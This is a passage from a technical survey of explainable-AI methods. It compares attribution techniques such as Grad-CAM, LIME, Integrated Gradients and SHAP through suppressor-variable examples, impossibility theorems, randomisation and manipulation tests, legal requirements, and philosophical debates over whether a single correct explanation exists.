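The columns also treat each object separately, although training examples affect a prediction only by changing parameters. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) prove that a trained network's prediction equals its prediction before training plus a sum of contributions. Each contribution belongs to one training example, one parameter and one training step, except for a separate term for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. Summing the contributions by example gives a data attribution, and summing them by parameter or layer gives a component attribution.

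A small invented case shows what a single total can hide. Suppose that two training examples affect a score through two layers as follows.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Example B | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A component attribution gives layer 1 a score of zero, although the largest contributions pass through it. The two examples' contributions through that layer have opposite signs and cancel out, and only the full table shows them separately.

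The equality is exact in theory, but a program has to approximate an integral for each training step. With 100 points per integral, the contributions that Eichin and colleagues computed reproduced every classification by three small networks. With 10 points, they matched only 74.8% of the classifications by a small network trained on modular addition. Storing all the contributions is impractical for most networks, because there is one for each combination of step, parameter, training example and output. The framework also leaves out input features, which Eichin and colleagues say another method, DualXDA, combines with training examples.

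### Methods that read one object and score another

The inspected object is ambiguous when a method takes numbers from one object and assigns scores to another. Grad-CAM uses the activations and derivatives of a late layer but scores regions of the image, and Zhang and colleagues count it as feature attribution. It matches the layer to the image by position alone, so a cell in the top left of the feature map becomes a patch in the top left of the photograph. But each cell depends on a wider area than that patch. After three layers of 3 × 3 filters, one cell depends on 7 × 7 pixels, and deep networks have many more layers. A patch may therefore score highly because of something next to it.

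LIME queries the input-output function, reads the coefficients of its linear surrogate, and scores parts of the input. Creel notes that the original system never builds such a linear model in reaching its decision. The coefficients describe the surrogate, and they describe the original only as far as the surrogate fits it. Influence functions likewise read gradients with respect to parameters but score training examples. An entry on the object axis should therefore state both what the method reads and what it scores. Grad-CAM's entry would then be "activations, image regions", which avoids having to choose one of the two as its real object.

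CNIL's own survey has a different ambiguity, because it defines "local" and "global" partly by the object a method inspects, whereas the usual definitions concern only how widely a claim applies. Berkouk and colleagues sort methods by "element of explanation". Local methods use elements that relate to a particular input, and global methods use elements that relate to the model's general functioning. The survey classes similar training examples as local, although they are not part of the input, and classes neurons and circuits as global, even when a researcher uses them to trace how a model answered one prompt.

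A method's object and scope can vary independently, as with the face-detecting channel described earlier. Under CNIL's definitions, patching on the Louvre sentence alone would presumably count as global because it concerns the model's components. But the component that restored "Paris" might have no effect when the sentence is about the Colosseum.

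## What makes an explanation correct, and how that is tested

CNIL's third question, "what makes the explanation right?", can mean either what principle connects an explanation with the output or what test an explanation has to pass. Berkouk and colleagues contrast the correlation behind gradient maps with the analogy behind retrieved training examples, which answers the question in the first sense. Their survey does not include the typology, so treating these principles as two positions on the criterion axis is an inference, though a fair one, since both concern what constitutes an explanation.

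An explanation can be incorrect even when its principle is known. For example, a program that computed the wrong derivatives would still produce a map of the correlative kind. Researchers base tests of correctness on at least five criteria: stated axioms, fidelity to the model's outputs, causal correspondence with the internal computation, agreement with the process that generated the data, and agreement with people or usefulness to them. These criteria can conflict even for a model with two features and no hidden units.

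### A feature that helps without being informative

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) describes a model that recovers a signal z, which is 1 or −1, from two measurements. The first measurement is the signal plus noise, x₁ = z + n. The second is only the noise, x₂ = n, which is independent of the signal. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ therefore always returns z.

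To keep the arithmetic simple, let the noise also be 1 or −1 with equal chances. There are then four equally common cases.

| z | n | x₁ | x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Predicting z from x₂ alone is no better than guessing, because z is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever x₂ is. With x₁ alone, the accuracy is 75%, because x₁ determines z when it is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0. Using both measurements raises the accuracy to 100%. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can use a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high, although age alone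 does not help predict the disease.

Different methods give the following scores for the second case in the table, where the input is (0, −1) and the output is 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion, zero replacement | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

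Three of the methods give all the credit to the measurement that contains no signal, and only the method in the last row gives it none. The example also shows that "correlation" is a loose description of gradient maps. Across the four cases, x₂ is uncorrelated with the output, but the output's derivative with respect to x₂ is −1 because the derivative holds x₁ fixed.

Whether crediting x₂ is a mistake depends on the criterion. The model subtracts x₂ and would often be wrong without it, so an explanation that left it out would misdescribe the model. But an explanation that called x₂ important could lead a doctor or scientist to look for a nonexistent link between x₂ and the target.

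### Axioms

An axiom here is a property that a method must have for every model and every input. Testing whether a method has it requires a proof or a counterexample rather than an experiment. Integrated Gradients and SHAP owe much of their standing to axioms. Sensitivity, one of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, requires a feature to receive a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and get different outputs. The input (0, −1) and the baseline (0, 0) differ only in x₂, and their outputs are 1 and 0. Sensitivity therefore requires a non-zero score for x₂, so anyone who wants uninformative features to score zero has to reject the axiom.

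Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks but not as a definition of a correct explanation. Two methods can satisfy the same axioms and still disagree. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference in output from the baseline. Both are also linear in the sense that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Yet for x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), Integrated Gradients gave (8, 4) and Shapley values gave (6, 6).

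Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these two properties can even leave a user with no useful information about how the model behaves near an input. This is the result behind CNIL's remark about random explanations. A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare

f_A(x) = x with f_B(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x above it.

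Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of f_A and lowers that of f_B. An applicant who took the positive score as a reason to increase the feature would therefore be wrong about f_B.

The general theorem treats the user as running a hypothesis test. The user sees a feature's score and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity, here in its statistical sense, is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method,

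specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so the two can never add up to more than they would for a coin.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. A black image or a single sufficiently different training example usually meets the baseline requirement. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that have either behaviour near the input and continue in two straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough. Linear models are not, and most attribution methods recover their behaviour correctly.

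Bilodeau and colleagues also study how common failures are, because a worst-case theorem does not show this. They take the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope for between a quarter and a half of these models, provided that the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1. That condition is not quite sufficient. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the average is 0.64, but the score and the slope differ in sign only when a lies between 0.5 and about 0.56, which happens for 2% of models. The stated range does hold if the baseline values also average zero.

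Their experiments give better evidence about practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tabular records and three of images, and explained 20 test inputs per network. They used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked these predictions by running the network on 20 copies of each input with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. SHAP's poor result on images may be partly because it scored groups of pixels, while the test concerned single pixels.

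Defenders of complete methods can reply that the tests use the scores for a purpose they were not designed for. Complete scores correctly divide up the difference between the output and the baseline output for both f_A and f_B. The reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up a common use of the scores. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

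For questions about how a model behaves on inputs similar to a given one, they recommend testing the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect a model whose output can move that much over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

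Other impossibility results use different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives one for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and contrasts this with the rich models that Bilodeau and colleagues need. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of individual features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, and reports a proof checked by computer. If "complete" means that the ranking must order every pair of features, a simple example shows the conflict. Suppose two features always have equal values, and one training run produces the model x₁ while another produces x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both.

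### Fidelity to the model's outputs

Under the second criterion, an explanation is correct if it predicts what the model will return. LIME uses this criterion most explicitly, since its regression minimises the mismatch between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. A tester can measure the same mismatch on new inputs. For explanations that only rank features, the usual test is to remove the highest-ranked ones and measure how much the model's output or accuracy falls. Pixel flipping is a version of this test that works one pixel at a time.

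The model x₁ − x₂ has an average squared error of 0. Setting x₂ to zero makes the model return z + n and raises the error to 1, while setting x₁ to zero makes it return −n and raises the error to 2. An explanation that credits both features therefore passes such a test, but one that gives x₂ no credit misses a feature that matters to performance. Retraining the model after each removal, as a test called ROAR does, would not change this result, because the best model without x₂ is right only 75% of the time.

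Removal tests have two more general problems. The first is that a half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because it has lost the relevant information. Retraining solves this, but the test then applies to a second model rather than the one being explained. The second problem is that removal tests resemble the methods they are used to evaluate. Wilming and colleagues point out that a removal test can itself be regarded as an explanation method, since it gives every feature a number. Ranking explanations by the effect of removing pixels one at a time will favour occlusion, which calculates the same thing.

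The choice of test can therefore determine which method ranks best. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein et al., 2024) applied 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods across different types of model and data, for a total of 7,560 combinations. It found that the metrics often conflicted and made rankings of methods unreliable. Haufe and colleagues add that developers of a new method could make it look especially faithful by choosing a metric that favors it.

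### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose a weaker requirement, that an explanation should change when the model does. In their first test, they replace a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compare the new saliency maps with the original. In the second, they shuffle the labels of the training data and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing general about which images belong to which class, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

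"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the tests to several networks and image collections. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM gave nearly the same maps however much of the network was randomised. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any trained model. Such a map can look like a good explanation of the label "bird" simply because it outlines the bird.

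The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the sizes of the scores were similar. But the signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation that took signs into account fell to about zero almost at once. The visible outline comes partly from multiplying by the input. On a black background where every pixel is 0, gradient times input is 0 for any network, so the shape of a white digit remains visible even when the parameters are random.

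*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the images. In an ordinary picture of a digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The paper instead uses images with multiple objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient. The original experiments still show that Guided Backpropagation's maps can be insensitive to the parameters on common data sets, but not that they are insensitive in general.

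Passing a randomisation test is also weak evidence of correctness. A program would pass both tests if it used the network's parameters only to seed a random number generator and then gave each pixel a random score. The tests are suited to rejecting unsuitable methods, which is how Adebayo and colleagues present them.

### Manipulated explanations

An explanation may also change when the output does not. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their explanation maps would match a target of the experimenters' choice. If g is the network, h the explanation method, x the original image and hᵗ the target map, their program looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

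‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The first term brings the map closer to the target, the second keeps the output where it was, and γ sets the balance between them. The program starts from the original image and changes it in a few thousand small steps. During the search it replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to work out how to change the map. The final check uses the original network.

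Six explanation methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP, were each tested on 100 randomly chosen images. Hardly visible changes to the images made the explanation maps closely resemble their target maps. For example, a picture of a dog received the explanation map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. Results were comparable for three other networks and a second image collection.

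Berkouk and colleagues describe such manipulation as making an explanation pick out pixels other than those that most influence the prediction. For the gradient method, this is not quite right. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.001 sin(1000x₂).

At x₂ = 0 the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1, the same as for x₁. Raising x₂ by 0.0016 reduces the derivative with respect to x₂ to 0 but changes the output by only 0.001. Both values are correct for the inputs at which they were calculated. They differ because the function has ripples that barely affect the output but are steep enough to control the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues find the same cause in real networks. They prove that how much the gradient's direction can change depends on the curvature of the surface of constant output. In ReLU networks, this surface has kinks where the curvature is unlimited.

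Their remedy is to calculate the explanation on a copy of the network with smoother units. This largely restored the original maps, and it needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. Because the smoothed copy is not the deployed network, the explanation is more stable but less exact. For the rippled function this seems worthwhile, because few users want to know about ripples. It would be a bad choice for an investigator looking for that kind of weakness.

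### Causal correspondence with the computation

An explanation can predict every output of a network and still misdescribe how the network produces those outputs. Under the third criterion, the parts of an explanation must correspond to parts of the network, and changing one of those network parts must have the effect that the explanation predicts. Activation patching tests this for single components, and causal abstraction tests it for a whole proposed algorithm.

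Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher claims that it first computes a + b in one group of units and then adds c. The input (1, 2, 3) gives 6. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the activations of that group into the first run, and lets the later layers finish. If the claim is right, the output is now 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the units hold only a, it is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and measures how often the proposed algorithm predicts the output correctly.

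This test goes further than comparing ordinary outputs, which would be the same whether the network added a and b first or b and c. But it covers only the inputs and units that the researcher tries, and more than one algorithm may pass it. Copied activations may also create an internal state that the network never reaches by itself, as with the half-erased photograph.

The third criterion agrees with the second about the suppressor. The model subtracts x₂, so an account of its computation that omitted the subtraction would fail when someone intervened on x₂.

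### Agreement with the process that generated the data

Haufe and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that crediting x₂ is an error. They propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary, but not sufficient, for the usual purposes of an explanation, such as checking a model against medical knowledge or discovering new relationships.

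Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores of many methods for a more general version of the example, in which the noise in the two measurements is normally distributed and only partly correlated. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance, both kinds of SHAP value and counterfactuals all involve the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. The suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative feature. If the noise in x₁ has three times the standard deviation of the noise in x₂ and the correlation is 0.8, the best model gives x₂ a weight 2.4 times as large as that of x₁, with the opposite sign. Keeping only the highest-ranked feature would then keep the suppressor, x₂, and discard the informative feature, x₁.

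Some methods did give the suppressor exactly zero. The simplest, called Pattern, replaces a linear model's weights with the covariance between each feature and the model's output (last row of the table of scores above). Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of Pattern and the other methods that passed to their use of correlations in the training data. That cannot be the whole reason, because conditional Shapley values also use those correlations but can still give the suppressor credit. In the small example, they give the suppressor, x₂, half the credit at (0, −1) and none at (2, 1), where x₁ = 2 already reveals the signal.

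Methods that report associations in the data, such as Pattern, can fail the fidelity criterion just as clearly as a gradient fails the association criterion. The model in the earlier example returned x₁ and ignored a second feature that had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The two features' covariances with the output are 1 and 0.8, so Pattern gives considerable credit to a feature that the model never uses.

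The association property is also a problem when features interact. Suppose that a and b are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both zero. This is awkward because Haufe and colleagues mention complex interactions between unknown genetic factors among the things scientists hope to discover with explanation methods. The definition refers to single features. Applying it to groups would avoid the problem, but then the pair (x₁, x₂) in the suppressor example would also qualify.

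It is also not obvious that a feature must be informative on its own to count as "informative". When x₁ is 0, knowing x₂ is enough to determine z. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this conditional dependence and note that it lets the model improve its predictions. It would matter to someone deciding which of two sensors to keep, but might not matter to someone looking for causes of a disease.

The criterion is easier to defend when people act on an explanation. Changing the entry x₂ in the model's input changes the output, but increasing the actual noise raises x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the output unchanged. Neither change affects the target. Haufe and colleagues warn that following a recommendation based on a counterfactual may therefore change the model's prediction without changing the target, as when treating a symptom leaves the disease untouched. A similar problem arises in hiring,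 where the weight a model gives to a protected attribute such as sex may exploit a difference between groups or correct a distortion in another measurement. A score for the attribute does not show which of these the weight does.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

In most real data, nobody knows which features are informative, so researchers who apply this criterion construct data in which the informative features are known. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) did this for a linear problem, which Wilming and colleagues describe as having 64 features, and found that many popular methods performed poorly.

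The 2026 revision of Haufe and colleagues' paper lists later, more realistic tests. One adds artificial lesions to brain MRI scans, so the experimenters know exactly which regions separate the classes. They used it to study how a network's earlier training affects its explanations. Another uses a gender-balanced text collection in which the experimenters control the words that reveal gender. Others are image tasks with linear and nonlinear relationships. A controlled study cited in the paper found that explanation methods favoured visually striking parts of an image whether those parts were informative, irrelevant or absent during training.

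Versions of Pattern for nonlinear models and for single inputs have improved results on some of these benchmarks. Haufe and colleagues say the new methods have the association property only under certain conditions. They also say that benchmarks can expose failures but cannot cover every real situation.

A benchmark of this sort also tests both whether the network uses the informative pixels and whether the map is faithful to the network. Suppose that a lesion covers 100 pixels and the network has learned to recognise it from 30 of them. A faithful map would highlight those 30 and score lower for missing the other 70. The "known answer" describes which parts of the data are informative, and it describes the network only if the network uses all of those parts and nothing else. To test fidelity in the same way, experimenters would need networks whose computation they had designed themselves.

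Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state the user's question before developing a method to answer it. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer which inputs can be dropped without harm. In the suppressor example, the developer needs to know that x₂ matters to the model's predictions, while the doctor needs to know that it has no connection with the disease.

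### Plausibility and usefulness

The fifth criterion is plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation convincing. It differs from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation agrees with what the model does. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews the case for keeping the two apart. If a network has learned to recognise a disease from a hospital's watermark, a faithful map highlights the watermark and looks implausible, while a map that highlights the lung looks plausible but hides the fault. Someone who sees only an odd-looking map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

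Even so, many papers have supported a new explanation method only with examples that look reasonable. Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers published from 2014 to 2020 at twelve major computer science conferences. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, one in three relied only on such examples, and one in five tested the method with users. These proportions may have changed since 2020. To encourage broader testing, Nauta and colleagues divide explanation quality into twelve properties, including correctness, completeness and compactness, which a method may have to different degrees.

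Researchers can measure an explanation's plausibility by asking people whether it is good, and its usefulness by testing whether it improves their performance on a task. Nauta and colleagues report that Doshi-Velez and Kim classify tests into those with experts doing their real work, those with lay people doing simplified tasks, and automatic measurements without people. Trials with experts are the most relevant but the most expensive. Studies with lay people are hard to replicate, and their participants tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations.

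Usefulness is the harder standard to meet. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI systems. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether or not it was correct. How much an explanation helps people does not show whether it is faithful to the model. A faithful explanation may be too complicated to help anyone, while a simplified or even false one could improve decisions by prompting people to check their work.

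### Legal adequacy

Courts also have to decide whether an explanation is good enough for a particular person, as the Court of Justice of the European Union did in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the assessment had worked. The Court held that the GDPR entitled her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, but not to give her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. If the company claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

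The ruling combines two of the criteria. The words "actually applied" require fidelity, which excludes a plausible story about some other procedure, and the intelligibility requirement means that the recipient must be able to understand the explanation. The ruling does not require the data to have any real connection with a person's ability to pay. If a lender's model contained a suppressor like x₂, the lender could tell an applicant that a different value of that variable would have changed the result. This would be true of the procedure, even though the value had nothing to do with repayment.

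American law requires a different form of explanation. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, generally no more than four, and cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. A ranking of features resembles such a list, while the Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. An accurate explanation may therefore satisfy one legal system but have the wrong form for the other.

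Neither rule sets an acceptable level of error or a way to measure it. Berkouk and colleagues argue that researchers, influenced by business among others, develop standards for a good explanation well before regulators adopt them. The Austrian case is consistent with that view, since Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, eight years before the Court suggested something similar.

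## Whether there is one correct explanation to find

A test of correctness compares an explanation with something, such as the model's outputs or its internal computation. Choosing what to compare it with does not settle whether a decision has a single correct explanation that existed before anyone asked for it. Philosophers would usually call that question ontological, but CNIL uses the word for the question of what makes an explanation right. Two researchers could agree that an explanation is right if it predicts the results of interventions on the network, but disagree about whether more than one explanation can do so.

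### Four paradigms

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, use "ontological" in the philosophers' sense. They read the papers that introduced well-known explanation methods and infer whether the methods' developers assumed that explanations exist (ontology) and how far the developers thought people could know them (epistemology). They sort these assumptions into four paradigms, a term they take from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

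| Paradigm | Do explanations exist? | How can people know them? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | Yes, independently of anyone's mind | Completely, by analysing the model |
| Contemporary realist | Yes, independently of anyone's mind | In part, from a particular standpoint or for a particular task |
| Interpretivist | Only in people's minds | By constructing them to fit human understanding |
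| Postmodernist | Only as relations between inputs, outputs or models | By comparison |

Mattioli and colleagues assign a method to a paradigm by looking at how its paper describes the explanation, how the method builds it, and how the paper evaluates it. For example, HINT trains a network so that its saliency maps resemble maps of human attention, which suggests that it belongs to the interpretivist paradigm.

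Four methods that all use backpropagation fall into four different paradigms. The plain gradient is logical positivist, because its definition is complete and its justification does not depend on how good the maps look. Grad-CAM is contemporary realist, because Selvaraju and colleagues supported it by showing that it locates objects in images, a task outside the explanation itself. LRP is interpretivist, because Bach and colleagues stipulate that an explanation is a sum of terms, one for each input dimension, and support the method mainly with pictures for readers to judge. Integrated Gradients is postmodernist, because it explains an input only relative to a baseline and Sundararajan and colleagues argue for it from desirable properties of the method.

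Mattioli and colleagues also classify LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals as contemporary realist. They classify concept bottleneck models as interpretivist. These models first predict concepts that people have chosen, then use those concepts to predict the label. Asking a language model to explain its own answer is postmodernist in their classification. So is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, if the aim is to learn how someone could exploit the model.

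Mattioli and colleagues advise users to choose a method whose paradigm suits their field. Medical researchers assume a reality outside the human mind, so they need methods developed or justified on that assumption. A method from another paradigm can still qualify if researchers validate it in the new field, as some have done with LRP. Without such validation, Mattioli and colleagues warn, using DeepLIFT in science leads to contradictions, because the method is based on the view that a single input cannot be explained by itself.

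### Identical scores in different paradigms

A small network shows how little may separate these paradigms in practice. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

and take the input (3, 1), where the output is 5. The gradient is (2, −1). LRP divides the output of 5 in proportion to the contributions 6 and −1, which gives (6, −1). These scores are the gradient times the input, as Ancona and colleagues' theorem requires, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives them too. One multiplication therefore turns a logical positivist explanation into an interpretivist one, which has the same scores as a postmodernist one.

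Mattioli and colleagues could reply that they classify assumptions, not scores, and that two people can make the same measurement for different reasons. This is a fair defence of the classification, but it weakens the advice, because a hospital that ran LRP and Integrated Gradients on this network would get the same two numbers from each method and have no reason to accept one result and reject the other.

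The indicators also put similar methods in different categories. The requirement that scores add up to the output counts as a sign of idealism in LRP. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have nearly the same requirement, except that their scores add up to a difference in outputs. Yet one is classified as postmodernist and the other as contemporary realist. When the baseline output is zero, as it is here, LRP and Integrated Gradients scores must add up to exactly the same total. Visual comparisons help classify LRP as interpretivist, but SmoothGrad, whose paper also relies on them, is classified as logical positivist. Influence functions are classified as logical positivist, while leave-one-out retraining, the quantity they were designed to estimate, is classified as contemporary realist.

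DeepLIFT's paradigm depends on how the reference input is chosen. The method is postmodernist when the reference is arbitrary, but contemporary realist within SHAP, where the references come from the training data. Shrikumar and colleagues had already used background frequencies as a reference for DNA sequences, so by the same reasoning the original DeepLIFT paper includes uses that fall under both paradigms.

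Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that they judge each method by its original paper and that later validation could change its classification. They do not report whether two readers applying the indicators separately would agree. They also say that a person's ontology partly determines their epistemology, since nobody can fully know an explanation that does not exist. The two dimensions are therefore not defined independently of each other, although the axes of a typology should be. The scheme seems more useful as a record of how someone has justified a particular use of a method. LRP could then have one entry for its original visual evidence and another for a later medical study.

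### The case for realism

A trained network normally goes through one series of activations for each input, and every intervention on it has a definite result, whether or not anyone studies it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue on this basis that networks contain explanations for researchers to extract. The idealised version, which they call the "ur-explanation", consists of the computations over the network's learned representations that lead from input to output. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. For example, an account of a network that adds three numbers would be wrong if it gave the additions in the wrong order, even if it gave the right outputs.

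Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property such as stripes. The activations must carry information about stripes, and removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Copying in activations from a striped image must also be able to make the network classify a plain image as striped. Researchers can test all three conditions, so this kind of realism has observable consequences.

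The philosophical support comes from the "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this argument to machine-learning models and then to explanations of them. Networks succeed on inputs that were not in their training data, and the natural explanation is that they have learned some of the structure of the world. This is a good reason to believe that a network has structure worth describing, but a weaker reason to believe that only one description fits, because several could account for the same success.

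Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what it is for and on the concepts its recipient already has. Someone who needs a safety guarantee, for example, needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They are therefore realists about what an explanation describes, but accept that it can be described in different ways.

### Pragmatism and pluralism

Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, while pragmatic theories define it as a good answer for a particular audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) draws this contrast and favours the pragmatic view for explainable AI, because users have to understand the explanations they receive. The paper also acknowledges that the main difficulty is defining "good" so that it doesn't depend only on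 each listener's taste.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes replacing explanation with understanding as the field's goal, for three reasons. First, philosophers of science traditionally require an explanation to be true, and he believes nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque network. People can, however, understand something through a model that is literally false, as scientists do when they use idealisations. Second, an explanation that suits a network's developers may be useless to a doctor or parole officer who uses the network without training in computer science. Third, people want explanations partly to decide whether to trust a system, and trust also depends on their goals and how much risk they will accept.

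Páez's first reason, the randomness in neural networks, now looks the weakest, because the randomness he describes enters through the selection of data, training and evaluation. A trained network usually gives the same activations for the same input, and researchers can trace causal paths through it by patching. The other two reasons do not depend on whether a true explanation is available; even a complete and accurate circuit diagram, for example, would not help the parole officer.

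Páez does not treat usefulness alone as enough for an explanation. He criticises the best-known pragmatic theories, by Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, for lacking objectivity, and he values simplified models because they give indirect access to facts that people could not otherwise grasp. Requiring this access to facts matters because a false story could also satisfy a user. But applying the requirement means checking the simplified model against the network, which raises the realist's questions again.

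Explanatory pluralism is the view that one phenomenon can have several explanations. The strongest case for it is that people ask different questions about the same thing. Ben, the refused loan applicant, would have been accepted with either savings of 0.5 or an income of 0.6. The two opposite rankings of the investments were both correct. A realist can accept this because the explanations do not conflict. Realism is harder to defend if incompatible explanations answer the same question, at the same level of detail, and pass the same tests.

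### Counting explanations in very small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts. They trained tiny networks to compute logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which algorithm the network uses and where each step takes place. Several algorithms compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

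In one search, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every unit in each circuit with a logic gate consistent with its activations. This produced 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. In the other search, they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for groups of units that matched its steps, using the swapping test described earlier for the network that adds three numbers. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

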